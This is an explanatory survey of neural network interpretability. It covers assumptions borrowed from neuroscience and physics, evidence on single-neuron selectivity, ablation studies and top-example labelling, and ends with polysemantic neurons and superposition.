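# Assumptions from neuroscience and physics that misled newcomers to neural network interpretability

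## The assumptions newcomers brought to trained networks

Interpretability is the study of what the internal numbers of a trained neural network represent and how they combine to produce an answer. The field is young, and it drew people and methods from older sciences that had worked on comparable problems. Neuroscientists had spent decades trying to explain behaviour from the activity of cells, and physicists were used to describing enormous systems with a few equations. Newcomers from these fields expected each neuron to stand for one concept, each function to have its own place, and a few simple laws or a tidy algorithm to account for the whole network. Experiments have since contradicted or limited each of these expectations, although work from 2026 partly supports some of them.

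### What a network is made of

A neural network is a long calculation built from small repeated steps. The smallest is the neuron, or unit, which multiplies each number it receives from other neurons by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that real neurons inspired the artificial ones, and that at an abstract level both perform this weighted sum and nonlinear step.

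Nobody chooses a language model's weights by hand. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes, researchers start with random values, show the model a huge amount of text and have it guess the next word. After each guess, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times, and the resulting model can have billions or even trillions of weights that no person looked at while they took shape.

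Two designs matter here. Most of the early work on interpretability used convolutional networks, which process images. Such a network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so each set yields a whole map of activations, and researchers usually count that map as one neuron. Modern language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each position in the text, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling step, as

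$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as the layer finds it and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side. A head scores how relevant the other positions are to the current one, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and brings over a mixture of their contents in those proportions. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$: one table of weights, $W_1$, spreads the stream over a much larger set of neurons, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron by itself, and $W_2$ turns the result back into something to add to the stream.

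Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, the neurons of an MLP block are special axes in the space of possible activations, called a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because its coordinates could be rotated and the neighbouring weights adjusted to match without changing the network's outputs. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single neuron in an MLP block represents, but much less sense to ask this about a single coordinate of the residual stream.

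### What interpretability tries to find out

Together, the weights and activations describe the calculation completely but explain very little. Someone who had all of them on paper could not predict the model's response to a new prompt without doing the whole calculation. Researchers want a shorter description that is still accurate. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe the most ambitious version of this goal as a full specification of what the network computes, possibly as explicit as pseudocode (the informal notation programmers use to sketch a program).

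Most interpretability work tries to explain one behaviour at a time. It looks for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents and can use, and for circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that turn some features into others and finally into an output. Barez and colleagues count a study as mechanistic only if it both examines the network's internals and intervenes on them. Finding that a neuron is active whenever the text mentions Paris shows only a correlation. To show that the neuron affects the output, a researcher has to change its activation and see whether the output changes.

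### The toolkit from neuroscience

Neuroscience supplied two basic methods, recording and damage. In a recording experiment, a scientist shows an animal many stimuli and notes which ones make a given cell fire. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) traces how this method became standard and spread to machine learning. The method's most famous success came in 1959, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges in one small part of the visual field. Later researchers found cells further along the visual pathway that respond to larger and more complex patterns, up to "concept cells" that respond to one particular object however it looks.

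In an artificial network, researchers can also synthesise the image that excites a unit most. When they did, they found a familiar sequence in which early layers responded most to edges, middle layers to textures, and the last layer to object-like shapes. But for some units in the middle layers, nobody could find a meaningful description.

Chris Olah, one of the founders of the circuits approach, recalls in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]* (2021) once thinking the link to neuroscience was superficial. Olah changed position because the team kept running into things that neuroscientists had already found. *Zoom In*, an essay Olah and colleagues had published the year before, made the borrowing from neuroscience explicit by proposing that individual neurons, and even individual weights, were worth serious investigation.

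Barrett and colleagues note that neuroscientists concentrated on single, clearly tuned neurons partly because recording many at once was so hard. Researchers can easily record many neurons at once in an artificial network, so this reason for starting with the single neuron does not carry over.

The other method is to damage a part and see what stops working. Researchers call this a lesion in a brain and an ablation in a network. A parable from 2014, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, gives an orderly example of the reasoning. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with hammer damage, picks out the few that fail only at video, finds that their damage overlaps on the video card, and concludes that video needs the video card. The conclusion is right, but it doesn't explain how the card works.

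Lesion experiments can also mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran them on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. In simulation, they removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game when removed. A researcher following ordinary lesion logic would call these Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors, but no transistor is specific to a game. They implement simple operations, such as addition, which one game needed at that moment. Recordings were misleading too, because some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn,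 yet the five that Jonas and Kording display had no direct part in setting it.

It is debatable how much this proves about neural networks. A handful of people designed the chip, whereas training shapes a network, and Lindsay considers networks a better test bed for neuroscience's tools because they share more basic properties with brains. Jonas and Kording also concede that they might have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat one operation instead of starting a whole game. But ablation can mislead in any system, because it shows which parts a behaviour needs under the test conditions, and researchers can easily mistake this for evidence of the parts' function.

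### The toolkit from physics

Physicists tend to look less closely at a system's parts than neuroscientists do. They simplify the system until they can solve it, or let some quantity go to infinity so that the details average out, and then look for a few variables that govern what remains. The standard example is the gas law $PV = nRT$, which relates pressure, volume, amount and temperature. Physicists derive it for an infinite number of particles, but it describes real, finite amounts of gas quite accurately without tracking individual molecules.

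Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, make the most developed case for studying networks the way physicists study physical systems. They pair the harmonic oscillator, a system simple enough to solve exactly, with the deep linear network, which is an ordinary network with the nonlinear functions removed. They pair the infinite gas with a network that has infinitely many neurons per layer, where one can describe the population of neurons as a whole and ignore each individual. They pair the laws of Kepler and Boyle with scaling laws, formulas that relate a network's error to its size, its data or the computing power used to train it. They call the hoped-for theory "learning mechanics", and most of it concerns how training unfolds.

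The expectation of a tidy algorithm also comes from outside physics and neuroscience, through an analogy with software. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the binary code and the architecture as the machine that runs it. A compiled program normally has readable source code that a person wrote, but the analogy does not establish whether trained weights have anything comparable.

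### The assumptions as claims that could be false

All these expectations are nearly impossible to refute when worded loosely, because some neuron will look like a dog detector and some damage will always hurt one task more than another. The expectations need more precise wording before any experiment can count against them.

One assumption was that each neuron represents one concept. By Barez and colleagues' criteria, a neuron represents the concept blue if its activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and if changing that activation by hand pushes the model's output towards or away from blue-related things. A neuron that meets this standard for some concept is monosemantic, while one that responds strongly to two distinct concepts, and affects the output on both, is polysemantic. The assumption requires nearly all neurons to be monosemantic, so it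 fails if polysemantic neurons are common, as they would be under superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons. Bereska and Gavves explain that people hoped the assumption was true because understanding a whole network would then be no harder than characterising each neuron and its connections.

The slogan also suggests the converse, that the concept is represented in that neuron and nowhere else, which is a separate claim. A neuron could respond only to blue while a hundred others carry the same information, in which case deleting that neuron might change nothing. Calling two concepts unrelated is also a human judgment. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts that human language has no word for, so a neuron that seems to mix cats with cars might in principle be tracking something coherent.

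"One function, one place" is the assumption that a given function depends on a small, identifiable set of parts. If it holds, removing those parts badly harms the function and leaves most others intact, while removing other sets of the same size does the function little harm. The assumption fails if the function depends slightly on every part, or if the parts it needs also serve many other functions. Ablation alone may not show whether a function is local, because other parts can take over when the usual ones are removed. The answer can also depend on what counts as a part, since a function might be spread over thousands of neurons but confined to three attention heads. Simon and colleagues list locality among the often implicit assumptions of interpretability that a theory of learning should make precise and, where necessary, challenge.

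The expectation of simplicity combines two claims. The first is that some large-scale measure of training, such as the error on text the model has not seen, follows a formula with only a few variables. A fair test is whether the formula predicts results for networks that were not used to fit it. Any particular law can fail this test, but the general belief that such laws exist is harder to refute. Simon and colleagues grant that most large-scale statistics obey no simple law, "or at least don't seem to until plotted against the right quantity", so an apparent failure may only mean that nobody has found the right quantity.

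The other claim is that, on a given task, the finished network carries out a procedure short enough for a person to write down, and that the written version predicts both the network's answers on new inputs and the effect of altering an intermediate step. The claim is false for that task if the only accurate description is a long list of special cases.

Simple laws about a network's training or performance don't imply that its internal workings are simple, or the reverse. The gas law holds although nobody could write down the paths of the molecules, and a network could likewise follow a smooth scaling law while its internal workings remained too tangled to understand. It could also run a neat algorithm that it learned by a messy route. Simon and colleagues also separate these levels, describing their own project as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as its biology.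 They suggest trying to write a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels, and note that people invented deep learning because this is so difficult.

### How a network differs from a brain

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah's standard comparison of brains and artificial networks as objects of study, lists the advantages of working on artificial networks. A neuroscientist gets noisy recordings from some of the cells, for a limited number of stimuli, while an interpretability researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of images and then repeat the recording on exactly the same neurons. Neuroscientists are still mapping which cells connect to which, and even a finished map would not give the strength of the connections, whereas interpretability researchers can read every weight in a network. They can also easily switch off a neuron or edit a single connection.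 Finally, they can all study the same network. Olah and collaborators all know unit 4c:447 of the image network InceptionV1 as a car detector, while a neuroscientist who finds an interesting cell soon loses access to it.

Artificial networks also have fewer neurons to study, at least for vision. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons. InceptionV1, which reuses its weights across the image, has roughly 1,000 distinct neurons for early vision, even by a generous count, which is few enough to study one by one.

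Barrett and colleagues add that the experimenter knows the network's whole history, including every example it was trained on and the rule that set its weights. Lindsay considers this more access than neuroscientists have to even the simplest animals, such as the worm *C. elegans*. Only people who hold the weights have this advantage, and outsiders often cannot examine the internals of a commercial model. With full access, researchers cannot attribute a puzzling result to input from an unrecorded region, as a neuroscientist can, yet they still struggle to explain what they see. Lindsay takes this to mean that recording technology was never the only limit on neuroscience and that the tools of analysis may be lacking too.

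In a brain, nerve fibres take up room and signals use energy, which favours placing cells that work together close to one another. Simon and colleagues describe training as having four ingredients, namely an architecture, a dataset, an objective that measures performance on the data, and a rule for updating the weights. None of these has to penalise distance or energy use. Distance has no meaning within an MLP layer, because swapping two neurons along with all their weights leaves every output unchanged. A "place" in a network can therefore only be a set of parts, such as certain attention heads or certain neurons in certain layers, and the pressures that favour specialised regions in the brain give no reason to expect such sets to exist.

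## One neuron, one concept: the evidence and the tests

Neuroscientists proposed that a single neuron can stand for a single concept, debated the idea and partly gave it up before anyone looked for concepts inside an image network. Many of their objections also apply to artificial networks.

### From edge cells to grandmother cells

Hubel and Wiesel explained their edge-sensitive cells with a simple wiring scheme. Several cells, each responding to a spot of light at a different point along a line, all feed one further cell. That cell responds best to a bar or edge at the line's position and angle. Further layers could in principle repeat the step, combining edges into corners, corners into shapes and shapes into faces.

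In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski predicted that such a chain would end in "gnostic" cells, each devoted to one familiar thing. By 1972 Charles Gross and colleagues had found cells in the temporal cortex of monkeys that responded to complex shapes such as a hand. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers first used gnostic cells and face cells to explain how the brain represents objects.

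The best-known statement of the idea is Horace Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), which set out a "neuron doctrine" for the psychology of perception. Barlow proposed that sensory systems represent the world with as few active neurons as possible, and that an active neuron high in the system corresponds to something about as complex as the meaning of a word. This was milder than the later slogan, because Barlow thought a scene activates several such neurons at once, much as describing it takes several words.

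The extreme version, a "grandmother cell" that fires only when a person sees or thinks of their grandmother, got its name from a joke. Around 1969, Jerome Lettvin of MIT told students about a fictional surgeon who cured a patient's preoccupation with his mother by cutting out the cells that represented her. The joke combines two assumptions, that the cells respond to nothing else and that removing them removes the concept. Experiments on artificial networks later had to test the two separately.

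The closest thing to grandmother cells turned up in people with epilepsy, whose surgeons had placed electrodes deep in the temporal lobe to find the source of their seizures. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a neuron that fired for many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and another that fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. These concept cells probably fall short of being grandmother cells. The electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the neurons in the region, and patients have time to view only about a hundred pictures, so if just one cell in the brain responded to Aniston, researchers would be very unlikely to find it. Many cells must respond to her, and each probably responds to other things that the patient wasn't shown.

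By the 1980s, well before those recordings, connectionists, the researchers who built early neural network models of the mind, had argued for a rival view called distributed representations, in which many neurons jointly represent each concept and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Smolensky were among its main advocates. One argument is that a distributed code can represent more things with the same neurons. Ten on-off neurons can represent only ten things if each thing has its own neuron, but they have 1,024 possible patterns. A distributed code can also survive the loss of a neuron, and it can give similar things similar patterns, so that what a network learns about one carries over to the other.

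Neuroscience also moved away from the idea that each neuron represents one concept. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read information about a task after excluding the individually selective neurons. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) report that neuroscientists have often found single-neuron responses insufficient for understanding a computation. Modern networks descend from the connectionists' models, so newcomers who expected one concept per neuron were reviving a view that some of those models' developers had argued against.

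### Naming a neuron from its top examples

The view came back because the method was easy and the results looked good. A researcher runs a large collection of images or sentences through the network, sorts them by how strongly they activate one neuron, looks at the top few dozen, and names the neuron after whatever they share.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, applied this to a convolutional network trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The network was given no labels for objects, but detecting them could still help it classify scenes, since a bed is a large part of what makes a room a bedroom. A first test suggested that the network did use objects. Zhou and colleagues removed segments from each picture one at a time, keeping only the minimum the network needed to classify it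 correctly, and the bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms.

They then tested which part of a picture each single unit responded to by covering the picture with a small patch in about 5,000 different positions and recording how much the activation changed each time. They showed paid online workers the 60 images that activated each unit most, reduced to the regions that mattered, and asked them to name the common theme and mark any images that did not fit. To catch careless workers, they planted three clearly unrelated images among the 60. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three-quarters of their images. Themes in the early layers were mostly colours and simple elements, while units in the later layers responded more often to objects and whole scenes.

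Human labelling is slow and makes it hard to compare networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced it with a score. They assembled a set of images in which people had marked, in most cases pixel by pixel, where each of about 1,200 concepts appears. For each unit $k$ they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They enlarged the unit's map of activations to the size of the image and kept the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. Finally they compared this region with the region $L_c(x)$ that people had marked for concept $c$, adding up over the images $x$:

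$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score, called intersection over union, is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04.

That threshold is low. If the unit's region and the concept's region each cover 100,000 pixels across the dataset, an overlap of 8,000 pixels is enough, since 8,000 divided by 192,000 is about 0.042. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the match loose, putting it at only 30%. It also objects that even a good match does not show that the unit plays the concept's role in the network's predictions. Bau and colleagues partly answer the first criticism by showing that moving the threshold changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of networks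 stable.

Bau and colleagues also kept only the best-scoring concept for each unit, even when several passed the threshold. This choice matters more for the assumption that a neuron has one concept, because it gives every detector a single label whether or not the detector has a single meaning. A concept missing from the labelled images can't score at all. Online workers checked the method's labels for units that people had found interpretable. They accepted 71% in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer they accepted 37%, compared with 82%.

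The best-known example in text is the "sentiment neuron", which Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a network only to predict text, yet one of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable or hostile. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) say this finding influenced many later studies of selective neurons. They also note that when Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest ablated the neuron, the effect on performance was equivocal. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) list other studies that reported neurons for syntax, bias and particular sequences of words, and add that many of these studies checked their findings by intervening on the neurons.

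### What the top examples hide

Zhou and colleagues showed their workers only the top 60 images for each unit, out of a collection of about 200,000. The workers therefore saw 0.03% of the images and didn't see how the unit responded to the rest.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how badly this can mislead in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a transformer that converts a sentence into lists of numbers for use in other tasks. The team gave it 624,712 sentences from four collections. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that the final layer produces at a special token and called each number a neuron. Researchers often use these 768 numbers to represent the whole sentence.

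Neuron 221 seemed to respond to a different concept in each of three text collections. Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they opened with dates and recounted events, and in novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. The pattern within each collection was consistent, so a researcher who had only one collection would have had little reason to doubt the pattern they saw. Other neurons behaved similarly, showing an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

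Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences on similar topics lie close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along a direction are therefore often neighbours, so they share something even if the direction itself means nothing. Annotators added to the problem because some saw patterns far more readily than others. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions.

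Some neurons did have a stable relation to particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues split each neuron's activation range into five bands and counted how often common words appeared in each. For just under 2% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily through the bands in all four collections, far more often than chance would produce. Looking only at top examples, rather than the whole range, would probably have missed many of these relations.

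Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that synthesised images can also mislead. In an example they take from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, a neuron responds to images of random static, but a method that searches for its ideal input may instead produce a plain grey square. They worry that a vivid synthesised image encourages people to make three assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence: that the image represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron handles a well-defined part of the task, and that the neuron is typical of the network.

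### Are neurons better than random directions?

Sorting inputs by one neuron is a special case of sorting them by a direction. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of a layer's activations on input $x$, the top example for a direction $v$ is

$$x' = \arg\max_{x} \langle \phi(x), v \rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Choosing a single neuron means choosing a $v$ that has a one in that neuron's place and zeros elsewhere.

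In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) chose $v$ at random instead. The top images still seemed to belong together, for both handwritten digits and photographs. For example, the top images for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations, and that individual neurons have no special status. Their evidence was a few rows of example images, with no count of how often a pattern appeared.

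Bolukbasi and colleagues compared neurons with random directions in BERT. They showed two annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron or direction, and others were drawn at random, but the annotators weren't told which were which. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. The top-activating sentences had more in common than chance would explain, but neurons were no more likely than random directions to show a pattern.

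Bau and colleagues got the opposite result in an image network. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer, turning each unit into a mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer can reverse it. Yet the number of concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, and smaller rotations produced smaller falls. If concepts lay equally along every direction, that number should have stayed about the same.

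These results conflict less than they seem to. Szegedy and colleagues, like the BERT annotators, looked for any theme among the top examples, and people are good at finding one. Network Dissection requires a match with a fixed list of concepts over a whole set of images, which is less likely to happen by chance. Chance matches are still possible, since a fifth of the detectors remained after the rotation.

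The networks also differ in that the image units form a privileged basis, whereas what Bolukbasi and colleagues call neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about the neurons inside BERT's MLP blocks. It does show that the top-example method will produce meanings even where nobody should expect them.

### Removing the selective neurons

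A neuron can respond to one concept without mattering to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablating units and comparing the damage with each unit's selectivity. They adapted their measure of selectivity from neuroscience. For each class of image, they averaged a unit's activation over the test images. With $\mu_{max}$ as the highest of these averages and $\mu_{rest}$ as the average over all the other classes,

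$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}}$$

A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores $(3-1)/(3+1) = 0.5$. A unit active only on cats would score 1, and a unit with the same average for every class would score 0.

If a network relies mainly on its selective units, removing them should do the most harm. Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero in three networks of increasing size and found no such pattern. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from losing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so losing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the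 largest network, trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photographs, selective units were also no more important than others.

Other experiments in the same work suggested that networks that generalise better rely less on any one unit. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and these lost accuracy faster as units were removed. They also trained 200 networks on the same unshuffled CIFAR-10 images. The five that did best on new images lost less accuracy under ablation than the five that did worst. Batch normalization, a standard step that rescales activations during training, made units less selective. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that methods for finding a unit's ideal input "may be misleading". But they measured selectivity only for classes and left open whether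 the result would hold for other features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much overall accuracy falls when the unit is ablated, but argued that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They ablated a unit that responds to beds in a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy is an average over all 365 classes, so a 23-point loss on one class lowers it by only 0.06 points.

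Many other units behaved like the bed unit. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when ablated, although none lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. A unit's selectivity predicted how much accuracy fell on the class most affected by its ablation.

Because the test set has only 200 images per class, anyone who searches 365 classes for the one hurt most by ablating a unit will find some loss by chance. But chance losses would not repeatedly fall on classes related to the unit's top images, and in the examples that Zhou and colleagues show, the worst-hit classes fit those images well. For instance, ablating a unit for waterfalls hurt waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. However, Leavitt and Morcos point out that the class that suffered was not always the one for which the unit was selective.

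Recognising a class also takes more than one unit. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the one that most hurt accuracy on a given class. Averaged over classes, removing five units lowered accuracy by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing units at random had a negligible effect. For the classes they plotted, accuracy became very low only after 10 to 15 removals. The bed unit therefore supports the claim that a neuron can respond to one thing and that the network uses that neuron, but not the converse claim that a concept resides in one neuron.

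*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units are important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) argues that single units are worth studying because observing and manipulating them reveals which visual concepts a network uses to recognise each kind of scene. It acknowledges that this approach depends on interpretable units appearing during training.

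### Training networks to avoid selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos argue in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* that ablating single units could not have settled the dispute. One problem is redundancy. If several units carry the same important information, removing only one can make that information look unimportant. Earlier work by Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues had hinted at this. Their single-unit ablation results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues, but selectivity appeared to help when they removed units cumulatively.

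Redundancy aside, ablation removes a neuron from a trained network whose other weights were learned with that neuron present. It can show how the removal affects that network, but not whether the network needed to develop selective neurons or would have done better without them.

Leavitt and Morcos therefore intervened during training. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, and they added a term for selectivity to it:

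$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, in which $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. The second term, called a regularizer, contains $\mu_{SI}$, the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. The size of $\alpha$ sets the strength of this term. A negative value penalizes selectivity, so training reduces it, and a positive value rewards it. Leavitt and Morcos left the output layer out of the average because its units have to be class-selective for the network to give an answer. They trained 20 networks at each value of $\alpha$.

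Three standard convolutional networks tolerated large cuts in selectivity. Tiny ImageNet, the harder of the two image sets, is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network and images | Cut in average selectivity | Change in accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | up about 2 points, from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | no detectable change |
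| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | about 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | about 20-fold | down about 2% |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR10 | 5-fold | down 0.5% |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR10 | 10-fold | down about 1% |

Rewarding selectivity instead lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, even at the weakest setting, and a strong setting brought it down to about 25%.

The regularized networks lost some class selectivity altogether. The regularizer penalises selectivity in individual neurons, so training could have moved the same information onto directions that mix several neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the mixture of neurons with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the regularizer grew stronger, although it barely changed in the last two convolutional layers. A second comparison, which ignores rotations and similar rearrangements, confirmed that the regularized networks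 had learned different representations.

This is strong evidence that image classifiers can perform well with very little class selectivity in single neurons. An ordinary network may still use the selective neurons it has, because penalising selectivity produces a different network. Zhou and colleagues' bed unit came from a network trained without such a penalty.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why ordinary training produces so many selective neurons if networks can do without them. Their study, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, on which Leavitt and Morcos both worked, used a larger network, ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell over the next few. Ablating the most selective units in these layers did more damage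 during this early period than later, although ablating random units did even more damage at every stage. In the last group of layers, selectivity stayed high, and ablating selective units did more damage than ablating random ones throughout training.

The effect of the penalty depended on when it began. When Ranadive and colleagues strongly penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training, the network ended up clearly less accurate. When they applied the same penalty after one epoch or later, it did almost as well as a normal network. They suggest that a network is close to linear at the start of training, so later layers can pass along earlier layers' crude guesses about the class. Selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a finished network would then be left over from that phase. They could not explain why training suffers without this early selectivity.

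### What class selectivity leaves out

The index measures selectivity for the classes the network has to tell apart, but a neuron can represent something useful that isn't a class. A neuron that responds to curves is active for cats, wheels and teapots, so it scores close to 0 however reliably it detects curves. Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Jumpei Ukita on selectivity for the orientation of edges, the property Hubel and Wiesel had studied. Networks with more orientation selectivity tended to do better on new images, and ablating the most orientation-selective units did more harm than ablating the least selective ones. In language models, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. The experiments on class selectivity therefore don't show that other kinds of selectivity are dispensable.

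The index can also be high for a neuron with two meanings. Suppose there are ten classes, and a neuron averages 3 on cats, 3 on cars and 0 on everything else. Its average over the nine classes other than cats is one third, so it scores 0.8. With 200 classes, as in Tiny ImageNet, it would score 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic. Morcos and colleagues mention the reverse problem, that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. They repeated their analysis with mutual information, a measure of how much a unit's activation reveals about the class, and got similar results.

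Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, still link the search for interpretable neurons to the grandmother cell. They examined TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using records from a hospital emergency department. As concepts, they chose the patients' diagnoses rather than the network's own classes. For each neuron, they measured how strongly its activation was associated with each diagnosis, and what share of its total association that diagnosis accounted for. They then shuffled the patients' diagnoses many times to see what chance alone would produce. Less than 1% of the neurons passed the test on both measures.

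Knauer and colleagues did not ablate any neurons, so their result concerns only what the neurons respond to. The selectivity they measured also depends on the list of concepts. They used 24 broad categories of illness and several hundred narrower diagnoses, and the broad categories gave higher selectivity because each neuron's total was split among fewer concepts.

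## Why one neuron responds to several concepts

One neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 responds strongly to dog noses and metal poles, and possibly to boats. A neuron in the language model GPT-2 Medium responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows the images and passages that activate these neurons most, and traces the first explicit reports of such polysemantic neurons to studies of image classifiers from 2016 and 2017.

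Polysemantic neurons are more common in some networks and layers than in others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reports that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 match a clean feature, that polysemantic neurons make up a larger share of later layers, and that neurons that match a clean feature seem rare in large language models.

Whether a neuron appears to respond to several concepts also depends on the test. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) measures overlap in GPT-2 by listing the 30% of neurons with the highest activations for each class of text in a dataset. For the favourable and unfavourable film reviews in the IMDB dataset, the two lists share more than 60% of their neurons, compared with about 30% for two random lists. But both classes are film reviews, so a neuron that responded only to talk about films would appear on both lists. The overlap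 is therefore weak evidence that neurons combine unrelated concepts.

### More features than neurons

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Black and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary neurons. One responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and the other to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Neither neuron alone can identify a car wheel, but a later neuron that needs input from both will respond to car wheels and not to any of the other four things on its own. The later neuron will occasionally be wrong, since a picture with both a cat ear and a dumbbell would activate it too.

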